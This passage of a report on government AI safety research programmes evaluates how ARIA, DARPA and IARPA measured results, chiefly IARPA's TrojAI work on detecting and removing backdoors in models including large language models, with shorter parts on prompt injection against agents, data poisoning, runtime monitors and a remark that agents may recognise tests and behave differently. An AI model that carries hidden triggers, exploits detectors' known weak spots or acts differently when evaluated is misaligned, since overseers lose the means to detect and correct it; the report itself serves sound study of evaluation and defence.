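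These reviews mainly decide what a team does next. The call sets no score that a team must reach to keep its funding. ARIA will judge each project on many qualities, including how precise the specification is, how realistic the assumed attacker is, how well the software resists attack, how much AI contributed, and whether anyone is likely to use the result. Frequent reviews make sense when AI is improving quickly, because a target that is ambitious in September may be easy by the spring.

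The attacks test the assumptions behind a proof, such as that the specification is complete and that the trusted components are reliable. A successful attack would reveal a specific gap for the team to fix.

An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret, since the Red Team has only a week. In HACMS, the attackers had six weeks at a time. If the Red Team has a one-in-three chance of finding a particular flaw in a week, it will miss the flaw two times out of three. If it attacked the same software in six cycles, with the same chance each time, it would miss the flaw only about 9% of the time. But Blue Teams are supposed to move on to new targets, so some software may face just one attack. Blue Teams that build each target on the last would get more useful evidence.

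The Red Team may also have too much work. ARIA expected it to deal with three to five Blue Teams at once. If all eight funded projects are Blue Teams on the same schedule, it has to attack eight different systems in the same week. AI can speed up the attacks, but if the Red Team still runs short of time, the software would look more secure than it is.

Trends in the results will also be hard to interpret. If the Red Team breaks more systems in the fifth cycle than in the first, the proofs may have become worse, or the targets may have become harder to verify. The call does not include Red Team attacks on the ordinary software that a verified component would replace, so there is no baseline like the one in HACMS to help show how much the proof added.

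ARIA requires independence, so the same organisation cannot be both a Blue Team and the Red Team. The Red Team works under a service contract with payments tied to the cycles, while the Blue Teams receive research funding. However, ARIA pays both sides, and the Red Team also advises ARIA on designing the evaluations.

The call excludes phishing and other ways of tricking people, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers, and physical attacks such as measuring a chip's power use. It estimates that pure cyberattacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would not prevent most of that cost.

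ARIA considers adoption necessary for success, but the cycles are also too short to measure it. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. Teams own the software, but if they have taken no steps to commercialise or deploy it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the teams to release the software openly.

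### Results by December 2026

The theory teams have not yet published their main result. ARIA wanted them to write a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs, and under its 2025 schedule they were due to deliver a full specification in September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the definition as an intended output. ARIA had listed 22 theory projects in June, and by September it had marked at least seven of them as closed. The label does not distinguish finished projects from those ARIA stopped early.

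In an April 2026 paper on Ammann's reading list, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, study how to combine Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system into one for the whole. This addresses an obstacle to large proofs, since a grid is too big to analyse all at once, but it is still a long way from software that a grid engineer could use.

ARIA had chosen nine teams for the first-phase applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The best-documented project is SAILS, a project on medicine supply chains led by the start-up HASH. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for AI with guarantees. They are now working with companies to build and test some of these.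 ARIA has reported no savings, delivery improvements or verified safety limits from the project. Such results would have been due in the cancelled second phase.

The cybersecurity teams were due to finish their first cycle in late October 2026. ARIA does not appear to have published any results from it, including whether the Red Team broke into anything.

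## Who measures the results: independent test and evaluation teams

DARPA and IARPA, like ARIA, tried to keep the teams that built systems separate from those that measured the results, because a team that designs its own test can make its work look better than it is without cheating. It can choose a task that suits its method, stop testing when the results look good, or compare itself with a weak alternative. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* advises evaluators to try to break a defence rather than support the claims made for it, which is difficult for people who have spent years building it.

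A test and evaluation team defines the task, prepares test data and keeps some of it secret, and builds the software that runs the tests. It also measures how well existing methods do, as a baseline for the new ones. Then it scores the performers' work and reports the results. In XAI the evaluators gave up most of these jobs, in GARD the government shared them with a contractor, and in TrojAI the evaluators did nearly all of them.

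### Grading the experiments in Explainable AI

When DARPA dropped XAI's common problems, the Naval Research Laboratory no longer had a shared test to run. For the programme's final year, the laboratory's evaluators developed an explanation scoring system to grade the design of each team's user study. It covered the task and its subject area, the explanations and the interface that presented them, the choice of participants, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. A grader could object, for instance, that a study had no control group, or that it tested a tool for doctors on people with no medical training.

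The grades addressed a weakness, since many computer scientists had little experience running psychological experiments. The programme's most effective teams combined expertise in computer science and experimental psychology.

The grades did not replace the lost comparison between teams. Even the Georgia Tech experiment that found no benefit from explanations could have earned a high grade. The laboratory's role had become similar to that of a journal referee, who can criticise an experiment but does not repeat it, and the builders kept control of the task and the comparison.

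### Three parties in GARD

DARPA split the evaluation work in GARD between a "Government Evaluator", a role not open to bidders, and a contractor. The evaluator devised the scenarios and ran the evaluations. The contractor built the testbed, including the attacks and the existing defences used as baselines. An organisation could bid both to develop defences and to build the testbed, but DARPA barred any organisation it chose for defences from working on any part of the testbed.

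Under this rule, the contractor that implemented the attacks and baselines had no defence of its own being evaluated. This mattered because one of GARD's two main measures compared each new defence with an existing one, so a badly implemented baseline would have made every new defence look better. A weak attack could have had the same effect.

The defenders still knew a good deal about the test. DARPA invited them to help discuss the scenarios, promised them "ample notice" before each evaluation and limited the attacks to published ones. This gave teams time to prepare for complicated scenarios and a chance to point out unrealistic ones. It also meant that the evaluation showed how a defence copes with attacks its designers expected.

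### How TrojAI tested detectors on secret models

TrojAI's evaluators kept much more hidden. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a programme that began in 2020 with one goal, to detect whether somebody had hidden a Trojan in a finished model. They assume a buyer who cannot inspect how the supplier trained the model. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and added a second goal, removing a Trojan without ruining the model. The programme was planned for two years but ran for more than four, with the last rounds of testing in late 2024.

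The performers worked in four groups, led by the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran the tests. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories also worked on evaluation.

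There were 26 rounds, 24 on detection and two on removal. A detection round worked like this:

1. The evaluators trained a large set of models and planted Trojans in about half of them.
2. They published some of the models, with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept a test set secret, and usually a second secret set, the holdout, to check for overfitting, which means learning the quirks of particular models instead of the general signs of a Trojan.
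3. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST.
4. NIST ran the program on the secret models, on machines cut off from the internet. For each model, the detector gave a probability that it contained a Trojan.
5. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A team could try again after roughly 12 hours.

NIST withheld the test models from the teams because researchers might have examined them by hand, and IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically. Sending the models out would have saved a lot of software engineering.

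The evaluators produced 19,264 models for the rounds of detector testing, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters. They trained another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough to use.

It was also hard to say what a detector should count as a Trojan. If a model keeps mistaking one road sign for another, someone may have sabotaged it, or its developers may have trained it badly. An attacker can also find a patch that fools a model with no Trojan. The evaluators therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to ordinary adversarial attacks so that the planted Trojans would stand out, but false alarms remained a major problem.

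### Two ways to score a detector

The evaluators first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If *q* is the probability a detector gives to the correct answer for a model, its penalty for that model is:

−ln *q*

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The target in the early rounds was half that, 0.345, which a detector would reach by giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time. The penalty is 2.3 when a detector gives the correct answer a probability of only 10%, and infinite when it gives 0%.

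Teams responded by keeping their detectors from giving overly confident predictions. They spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at telling the models apart.

The evaluators later switched to ROC-AUC (AUC), which is the chance that a detector assigns a higher Trojan probability to a randomly chosen model with a Trojan than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The choice of measure could change whether a detector was judged successful. In an August 2023 round, one team's six detectors ranked the models almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.999, but their average cross-entropy of 0.448 would have missed the old target.

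AUC suits research better, but a buyer with a single model has no others to rank it against and needs a cut-off for rejecting it. Test sets in which half the models have Trojans can also make a detector seem more useful than it is. If one model in 1,000 has a Trojan, a detector that catches 90% of Trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models will raise about 100 false alarms for every Trojan present. Trojans may be even rarer in practice, since scans of public model collections with TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attacks.

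### Results by type of model

Teams used two main methods. In weight analysis, they calculated statistics from a model's weights and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns that Trojans leave. This is fast, but it works best on small models and needs training examples. In trigger inversion, an algorithm searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces the same wrong answer. A clean model usually needs a large change, so a small one suggests a Trojan. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, although it requires much more computing.

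The way the evaluators built the test models could favour one detection method over the other. When they planted Trojans by retraining copies of one public model, weight analysis became easier, because a detector could look for odd differences from the original. They therefore trained models from scratch when they had the resources, which they did not have for large language models.

The table gives the highest AUC in the final report for each round, or the best team's average where only averages are available.

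| Type of model | Rounds | Secret test models per round | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Four, June 2020 to February 2021 | 100–288 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Small language models | Five, March 2021 to January 2022 | 360–504 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 and February 2023 | 144 and 185 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| PDF malware detectors | December 2022 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Agents that navigate a simple game | July and August 2023 | 238 and 296 | 1.00 in both |
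| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | March 2024 | 48 | 0.81 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Classifiers of Windows malware | August 2024 | 462 | 0.72 |
| Large language models that follow instructions | October 2024 | 136 | Below 0.6 |

For the first three years, the best teams did well on nearly everything. Later results were much less even, and did not simply get worse as models got bigger. Detectors did much worse on the Windows malware classifiers than on the language models in the April 2024 round, even though the classifiers were far smaller.

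In some later rounds, the evaluators also published fewer example models for teams to learn from, sometimes only one clean and one with a Trojan, because a real buyer would seldom have hundreds of labelled examples. Some of the change in scores may therefore be due to the harder test.

### How scores changed with the test data

The most striking drop in performance came between the two rounds on large language models. In April 2024, two teams perfectly separated clean models from those with Trojans. If half of the 12 test models had Trojans, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. But 12 models can represent very few kinds of Trojan. Six months later, no detector reached an AUC of 0.6 on 136 models of a different type.

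The evaluators had seen milder versions of this from the start. They tested each detector built for the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds of image classifiers on the models from all three rounds. Purdue University's group improved with experience. Its August detectors did poorly on the February models, and its December detectors handled the August models but not the February ones. Its best February detectors did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones. SRI's February detectors, however, did well only on the February models.

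Scores also varied within a single round. The evaluators calculated how often the better detectors in each round were right about different kinds of model. In the January 2022 round, which mixed several language tasks, these detectors correctly classified 32% of the models with one type of phrase as the trigger, compared with 86% of the others. In the May 2021 round, they correctly classified 47% of the models with a certain single-word trigger, compared with 90% of the others. Their average AUCs were good, at 0.88 and 0.90, but an attacker who knew about the weak spot would use that trigger.

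Making Trojans less reliable made little difference to how well detectors found them. Most of the Trojans in the rounds worked almost every time, and researchers suspected that less reliable ones would be harder to find. Carnegie Mellon's evaluators tested this with models from the August 2023 round whose Trojans worked only some of the time, and the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05.

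For February 2021 alone, the settings the evaluators controlled allowed about 900 million different models, too many to test them all, so they analysed around 300.

### Removing a Trojan

For the two removal rounds in 2024, the evaluators used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the Trojan's success rate removed) × (share of the model's accuracy kept)

Multiplying the two prevents a team from scoring well by wrecking the model. On image classifiers, SRI's best method scored at least 0.94, reducing the Trojans' success rate to 7% while keeping nearly all of the models' accuracy.

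The results for large language models were poor. On the leaderboard in December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the Trojans still worked 66% of the time. Doing nothing would have scored about 0.43, judging by the leaderboard's averages, which imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean. The evaluators set the first share to 1 for clean models, so a method that did nothing would get full marks on each of them.

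Another team reduced the Trojans' success rate to about 40%, but its models then scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, about the score expected from guessing.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is "still unsolved" and that large language models present a "security crisis". TrojAI largely achieved its original goal for the kinds of model common when it began, under the conditions its evaluators tested, but it achieved neither goal for the large language models in its final rounds.

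### A shared sponsor

IARPA paid for both the detectors and the evaluation, and an agency wants its programmes to succeed. IARPA staff, evaluators and performers wrote the final report together.

The separation still made a difference. In the chapter on trigger inversion, the performers list the rounds in which their methods worked acceptably, including the perfect scores on language models in April 2024. The evaluators report the October failure in another chapter. A reader of only the performers' account could easily conclude that they had solved the problem for large language models.

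*What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us* (2021) argues that a government can be an "honest broker" in testing AI-based security tools, because it can compare rival companies' products impartially while protecting their intellectual property. GARD is one of its examples. The argument is a good response to the worry that one company will judge another unfairly, but it is weaker when the government has also funded the tools.

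A better safeguard is to let outsiders take part. NIST accepted detectors from teams that IARPA had not funded, and anyone could download the published models. Reese and colleagues say the wider research community took part less than they had hoped, so the programme got only some of the benefit.

Independent evaluators also make mistakes. In the March 2021 round, some models labelled clean had Trojans. The evaluators left that round out of their later analysis.

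### Tuning to the test

A team that can submit a detector every 12 hours can gradually learn what scores well on the secret test, even if it never sees the models. The holdout set was meant to reveal this, since a detector tuned to the test set should do noticeably worse on the holdout.

The evaluators checked several teams' submissions to the February 2021 round and found no such gap, but they did find overfitting to the published models. Purdue's group followed a poor first attempt with three detectors that did very well on the published models and badly on both secret sets. Without the secret data, these three would have looked like the group's best work. Its next detector did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones, and it passed the round.

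This is good evidence for keeping data secret, though it comes from one round. A second secret set also cannot detect every kind of tuning. The holdout models came from the same process as the test models, so a detector tuned to that process would do well on both. The comparisons between rounds were a harder test because the process changed.

A pass mark can also affect how far teams try to improve their scores. In nine rounds from June 2020 to January 2022, the cross-entropy scores reported for Purdue's trigger inversion ranged from 0.26 to 0.34, all under the target of 0.345. The evaluators noticed that teams tended to try more experimental techniques after passing a round. That may have been sensible, but it means the scores do not necessarily show the best a method could do.

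### Attacks that stand still

A score describes how a defence did against the attacks in the test. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews research on adversarial robustness, identifies eight assumptions that the field relies on without checking. The one it ranks as most consequential is that withstanding a fixed set of attacks shows a system is safe. New attacks routinely get past defences that passed tests once considered sufficient, so rankings of defences can quickly go out of date. Another assumption is that average performance is a good guide to the worst case, but TrojAI's results for particular triggers contradict this.

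DARPA addressed this in GARD by having the testbed contractor add new attacks as researchers published them. TrojAI's evaluators changed the models and triggers from round to round. Before the Android malware round, they also tried existing detection methods on their own models. The best method had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger, which suggested that the round would be difficult. Several teams still came close to a perfect score, so they had improved on those methods.

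The evaluators planted the Trojans before they saw the detectors. A real attacker with a copy of a detector could keep changing a Trojan until the detector missed it. ARIA's Red Team is closer to such an attacker because it watches the builders at work and designs its attacks around their software.

### Results that nobody publishes

Even when a team other than the builders measures the results, outsiders may not see them. GARD's managers could see the scores for the teams' defences, but DARPA does not appear to have published them.

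TrojAI's leaderboard avoided this problem because NIST's software posted the scores automatically when a test finished, before anyone knew whether they were good or bad. The full analysis came out in January 2026, more than a year after the October 2024 round on language models.

An agency may have good reasons to keep some results private, such as to avoid telling attackers which defences are weak. It can often still publish the scores, as TrojAI shows. NIST reported how well each detector did without releasing the secret models during the round.

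## When foundation models overtook a programme's assumptions

TrojAI's detectors worked well for three years on the kinds of model that were common when the programme began, then failed on large language models that follow instructions. IARPA found this out because its evaluators kept changing the test. DARPA's XAI, Assured Autonomy and GARD also assumed fairly small models built for one job, but the field moved to foundation models, of which large language models are the best known. Developers train foundation models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks.

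### How a solicitation goes out of date

Bidders cannot plan or price research until they know what kind of model it concerns, what the model has to do and what might go wrong. The agency therefore settles these points in the solicitation. Evaluators build test data and software around them, and teams hire people who know the subject, so changing them later wastes some of that work. Because research starts months after the solicitation and can run for four years, the final results may answer questions that a programme manager wrote down five years earlier.

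In *Frontier AI for National Security*, DARPA programme manager Matthew Marge (2026) charts the computing power used to train leading models, with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. The table compares those two release dates with the programmes' planned dates.

| Programme | Assumption that expired | GPT-3 (mid-2020) | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | A classifier or small control policy makes a decision, and the system explains it to one user | Start of the fourth year | The year after the programme ended |
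| Assured Autonomy | The learned parts are small enough to verify exactly | Start of the third year | Seven months after the end |
| GARD | The attacker alters images, sound or video | First year | About a year before the end |

Only GARD was still running when ChatGPT appeared. Foundation models overtook the other two programmes' results after the research had ended, so shortening those programmes would not have helped. If XAI had lasted two years instead of four, it would have finished before GPT-3 and studied even older models.

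### Explaining a language model

Many XAI teams used attribution methods, such as saliency maps, to score how much each part of an input affected the output. Researchers can apply the same idea to a language model by scoring each word of the prompt, but the result is much harder to read. If a model writes a 300-word answer about a 2,000-word document, a full set of scores contains 600,000 numbers, one for each pair of a document word and an answer word.

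The scores may also measure the wrong thing. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research plan for a new programme, criticises many methods for showing only that a "feature mattered", not what caused the decision or how the model would behave under stress. It also says that interpretability methods "do not currently scale", but gives no measurements. The problem is worse with AI agents, because an agent may take hundreds of actions and fail because of something near the beginning, which a heat map for the last action would miss.

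A language model can also explain itself in words, as Berkeley's driving model did. DARPA warns that automated explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that make people trust a system too much. XAI researchers had already found that people liked explanations even when these did not help them, and the Georgia Tech team realised they had been seeing patterns that were not there.

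XAI's research questions therefore transferred to foundation models better than its techniques did. DARPA's 2026 plan still calls for explanations tailored to different users and for tests of whether those explanations help people do their jobs. A user study with a control group can test this equally well for a chatbot or a drone.

### Malicious prompts and altered images

GARD's researchers could define an image attack precisely by capping how much each pixel changed, and adversarial training was meant to protect against any attack within that cap. Text has no obvious equivalent, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and an attacker can rewrite a whole prompt and still ask for the same thing. A harmful prompt also doesn't have to look like a harmless one. In April 2025, IARPA's director, Rick Muller, told an audience that to break a language model's restrictions, "sometimes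 it really just takes asking them in the right way" (Executive Gov, 2025).

Developers can still train a language model on examples of attacks, but they cannot easily say which attacks the training covers. They therefore lose the main attraction of adversarial training.

GARD's main measure, the DFOM, still applies to foundation models. Suppose an AI agent completes 80% of its tasks normally, 20% when the web pages it reads contain hidden malicious instructions, and 50% when it faces the same attack with a defence. The DFOM is (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.5, so the defence recovers half the loss. As with images, the figure means little unless the evaluators attacked the defence as hard as a real opponent would.

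DARPA now expects AI attackers to make thousands of attempts per second and learn from the responses. Even without learning, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts per second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, would succeed in about 17 minutes on average. At that success rate, a test of a few thousand prompts would probably record no failures.

TrojAI provides the closest comparison between defences for image classifiers and language models, although it concerned hidden Trojans, not malicious prompts. The best method for removing Trojans scored at least 0.94 for fidelity on image classifiers but only 0.52 on language models, which was not much better than doing nothing.

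DARPA now wants researchers to defend against poisoned data by limiting how much any suspect part of the training data can influence the model, rather than by finding every bad file. It considers guaranteeing the integrity of training data gathered from the whole internet "likely intractable", and notes that a small, constant number of malicious files can plant a back door.

### The size of networks that tools can verify

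Assured Autonomy's clearest proofs concerned a collision-avoidance network with eight inputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues represented Boeing's 24-layer taxiing network with a table of measured error rates instead of analysing its weights. By 2022, companies were building models with hundreds of billions of weights.

Exact verification becomes difficult in networks far smaller than foundation models. Tools like Marabou treat each simple unit in a network as having two modes, on and off. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The tools can rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but each added unit can double the number of combinations. Language models also contain operations that don't have just two modes.

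A much faster tool would not solve the whole problem, because it would still need an exact statement to prove, such as "Turn away when the other aircraft is closer than 2,750 metres". An instruction like "Give the analyst an accurate summary" is too vague to prove.

Runtime monitoring has transferred better, at least as a design. Cofer's team let an untrusted network steer an aircraft while simpler software could slow or stop it. DARPA's 2026 plan describes much the same arrangement for AI agents, with a secure enclosure that limits what an agent can do and software that can withdraw the agent's tools. Checking every action beforehand would be too slow, so one proposal is to require advance approval only for high-stakes actions and check the rest afterwards. Deciding which actions are high-stakes is harder for an agent with access to email and a database than for an aircraft on a runway.

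### Changes to programmes already under way

IARPA responded most directly. It extended TrojAI in 2022, and the evaluators added large language models in the programme's last year. ARIA rewrote its thesis for Safeguarded AI around fleets of AI agents, and DARPA built the AI Cyber Challenge around language models from the start.

TrojAI's evaluators could add new models while keeping their secret tests, scoring software and leaderboard, whereas an XAI team would have needed a new model, a new interface and new experiments. A programme can change direction with less work if its test system does not depend on a particular kind of model.

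More often, the agencies left the old programme alone and started another.

| Successor | Published | Planned research | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR | June 2022 | 48 months from January 2023 | Final phase, on the original schedule |
| BENGAL | November 2023 | Two years | Began in 2026, according to IARPA |
| AIQ | June 2024 | 36 months from January 2025 | First phase ending or recently ended |
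| SABER | March 2025 | Two nine-month exercises | No published results found |
| CLARA | February 2026 | 24 months from June 2026 | First phase, on the planned schedule |
| AI Forge | June 2026 | Projects in six-month cycles | First set of challenges published |

### ANSR and CLARA: adding logic to machine learning

DARPA published the solicitation for *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) six months before ChatGPT's release, and the start date it told bidders to assume fell five weeks after the release. In the solicitation, DARPA called the trend towards ever larger models "not sustainable" because of the computing power and data they needed. Marge's chart shows that companies kept scaling up through 2025. DARPA's other objection has held up better: military systems often have little data and limited access to large data centres, and people need to be able to audit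 them.

DARPA designed ANSR after learning from Assured Autonomy that monitors could keep a vehicle safe when its network failed, but that a vehicle that kept switching to its backup could not complete its mission. Retraining was almost the only way to repair a network, and it might not remove the fault. DARPA therefore wanted to change the AI itself by combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules, equations or programs.

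In the approach DARPA sketched, the software alternates between adjusting the network to fit the data and searching for a symbolic model, built from known parts such as physical equations, that would reproduce the same data. Each step uses the other's result until the symbolic model stops changing. Engineers can then check that model against a specification. DARPA cited an earlier experiment in which a system learned a control policy as a short program and avoided crashes in an environment it had not seen before.

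The planned demonstration was an autonomous surveillance mission in a crowded city. A person would choose the area, and the system would decide where to go, work out who was there and map possible threats. The teams were to test the parts separately in simulation, combine them, and then run live exercises at military sites. A red team would vary the scenes, for instance by changing how people moved, and the goal was to keep the drop in performance below 5%.

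DARPA also wanted a tenfold improvement over existing baselines. It expected the best image-recognition systems to be about 60% accurate with a moderate amount of training data. Accuracy cannot rise tenfold from 60%, so the target only makes sense here as a cut in the error rate from 40% to 4%. As in GARD, better baselines would make such a target harder to reach.

DARPA announced the teams in September 2023 in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions*. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), their funding peaked at $19 million in fiscal year 2025 and fell to $4 million in the estimates for 2026. That drop fits a programme nearing its end. DARPA does not appear to have published results from the live exercises.

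CLARA takes the same idea further. Its manager, Benjamin Grosof, argues in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) that the industry builds its systems around machine learning, and that "tacking on" some logic afterwards is not enough. CLARA aims to build systems from several learning and reasoning components and to automatically produce a proof for each answer that non-logicians can follow.

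Logic of this kind tends to become impossibly slow as it becomes more expressive. Grosof gives the example of 600 statements, each of which may be true or false. Describing how likely every combination is would take 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of 10, the description needs only:

60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 numbers

The saving depends on the groups being independent. In a supply chain, a storm can delay many deliveries at once, and a model that treated the delays as independent would underestimate the danger.

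In Phase 1 of CLARA, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of automated reasoning. In Phase 2, it must combine at least three kinds in total. In both phases, answers must be fully verifiable, with an error rate no worse than the state of the art. Computing time may grow no faster than a polynomial function of the input's size, such as its square or cube, which rules out the exponential growth that makes exact verification so slow. In Phase 2, this limit also applies to training, and the systems must learn from less data than existing ones.

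The error target can change as the field advances, which is an advantage over a fixed score. But the team and the evaluators decide together what counts as the state of the art, so the target's difficulty depends on whether they choose a leading model or one that is easier to beat.

CLARA is also smaller and shorter than Assured Autonomy. In answers to bidders, DARPA (2026) limited each award to $2 million over two years, including any share of the costs the team pays itself. That is about a fifth of the original value of HRL's Assured Autonomy contract. DARPA (2026) moved the expected start to 22 June 2026 in an amendment.

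### AIQ: predicting what a model can do

DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) programme takes up the theoretical question that GARD left open. Its programme page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, objects that testers give AI systems quizzes designed for people, with no reason to believe a model would answer the same way if the questions were reworded. AIQ tests the hypothesis that mathematics can guarantee when a model will or won't have an ability.

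DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) assigns one set of teams to develop theories and another to check the theories' predictions on real models. It sets out three levels of difficulty: predicting a model's results on specific problems, on a whole class of problems, or from its architecture, such as whether Llama or Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning. Predictions for specific problems must be within 5% of the measured value.

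That target suits ordinary performance better than safety. If a theory predicts 99% accuracy and the model achieves 99.9%, the prediction easily passes, even though it overstates the number of failures by a factor of ten. A prediction that understated failures by the same factor would also pass, and that error would be much more dangerous.

DARPA tried to keep the results from depending on one model by requiring teams to test Llama and at least one other model from a list that includes image generators. The list reflects the models available in 2024, but Kitware, a software company with a $3.7 million contract to run tests, plans to use "current, full-scale AI models", according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records another DARPA award, to SRI, in May 2025, so the first 18-month phase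 should end in the second half of 2026.

### BENGAL and SABER: testing what people will use

IARPA designed its BENGAL programme for language models. *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023) called for tools that would work like a virus scanner, detecting problems such as invented facts and leaks of sensitive information. The tools had to work across different language models and their later versions, a requirement meant to keep the programme's assumptions from becoming outdated.

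Teams propose their own measures and targets, and an independent team checks the results three times in each 12-month phase. When IARPA decides which teams continue to the second phase, it also considers how easily others can install the software.

Although its phases were short, the programme was not quick to start. IARPA issued the solicitation in November 2023, but IARPA's *BENGAL* describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026, which would mean a gap of more than two years before the research began. Hansen, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk, gives an earlier start in an account of a 2024 summit. IARPA lists five research teams, with Los Alamos National Laboratory as the evaluator. It no longer lists bias as a topic, although the word is still in the programme's name.

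SABER, GARD's successor, keeps the older kind of model because the military still uses it. According to Executive Gov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, SABER aims to create an exemplary "AI red team" to test ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA says nobody has yet demonstrated attacks on these models in operational settings. SABER measures whether an attack stops a mission, whereas GARD measured how much accuracy a classifier lost. GARD's assumption about the threat was too narrow for AI as a whole, but it still applied to these systems.

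### Are multi-year plans wrong for AI?

Marge lists "multi-year, rigid government procurement" as a problem and six-month projects as the remedy. DARPA leads AI Forge with the National Science Foundation. Universities will do the research, and AI companies will provide access to their models. Eight companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence organisations helped choose the challenges in January 2026, and DARPA plans to revise them every six months. IARPA is also trying to move faster. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes a scheme to simplify and speed up the purchase of new technology.

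The case for short cycles is strong where the work depends on a particular model. ANSR's solicitation was wrong about how scaling would progress before the research began, and TrojAI's detectors lost their value within six months when the models changed. But BENGAL's delay came before the research, so shorter projects alone would not have prevented it. Six months is also too little time to train a doctoral student, or to develop an aircraft monitor and test it in flight.

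The opposing view is that governments should pay for theory and measurement that will outlast today's models. HACMS's methods did remain useful for years, and TrojAI's secret tests worked on models that did not exist when the programme started. But a proof covers only the conditions in its assumptions, so the strongest version of this argument, in a Defense One opinion article (2025), goes too far in claiming that a proof guarantees a system's behaviour even in conditions "not yet imagined".

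However, years of funding do not guarantee lasting theory. XAI never produced its computational model of explanation, and Draper thought GARD still had much theoretical work to do after more than three years. Tests can also become outdated. DARPA now worries that capable agents will recognise a test and behave differently during it.

On the present evidence, agencies have more reason to commit for years to a question and a team of evaluators than to a kind of model. TrojAI came closest to doing this, and it found where its detectors stopped working because it kept changing its tests.

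AIQ could provide better evidence if its theorists published their predictions and Kitware tested them on models released afterwards. If the predictions stayed within 5% without adjustment, that would favour long-term investment in theory. If the theorists had to start again with each generation of models, short cycles would look wiser, especially if AI Forge's projects produced tools that people adopted before the next generation arrived. If most of AI Forge's challenges survive several rounds of revision, the questions are changing much more slowly than the models.

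## What remained: software, datasets and trained researchers

A programme can miss its targets and still leave behind software that people use and researchers who know the subject. This is an appealing defence of GARD and XAI, because DARPA published GARD's tools but not its final scores, and XAI produced a toolkit but not its computational model. Testing the defence requires tracking the tools' use and the researchers' careers after each programme ends.

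### Ways to measure what lasts

A commit is a recorded change to a program's code, and a release is a version that its developers publish for others to install. Recent commits and releases show that somebody is still working on a tool, but they do not show whether anybody uses it.

Download counts come closer to measuring use, but much of the downloading is automated. Many companies' systems reinstall every library each time a programmer changes the code, so a team that makes 50 changes a day would account for about 1,500 downloads a month. Citations show that researchers know about a paper, but its code may have stopped working years ago. A contract shows that an agency thought a tool was worth paying for, even if few of its staff use it.

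The date a tool's funding ended can also be unclear. Two of the tools below lost DARPA's support but gained another Pentagon sponsor, so their survival does not show that they could continue without public money.

| Product | Origin | Latest evidence | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | IBM, 2018; later part-funded through GARD | Release in July 2025; about 27,700 downloads a month in June 2026 | Still in use, no release in the following 11 months |
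| Armory, original version | GARD | Last code change in January 2024 | Abandoned in favour of a successor |
| Armory, successor | GARD and a Pentagon testing programme | Release in June 2024; code changes until July 2025 | Absorbed by the testing programme |
| XAITK's saliency package | XAI, then the same testing programme | Version 0.14.2 in February 2026 | Maintained |
| AI Cyber Challenge finalists' systems | DARPA and ARPA-H prizes | Researchers adapted one in 2026 | Open source, but hard to use |
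| AI Cyber Challenge's planted flaws | The competition's organisers | Researchers tested new AI agents on them in 2026 | In use |

### ART, which predates GARD

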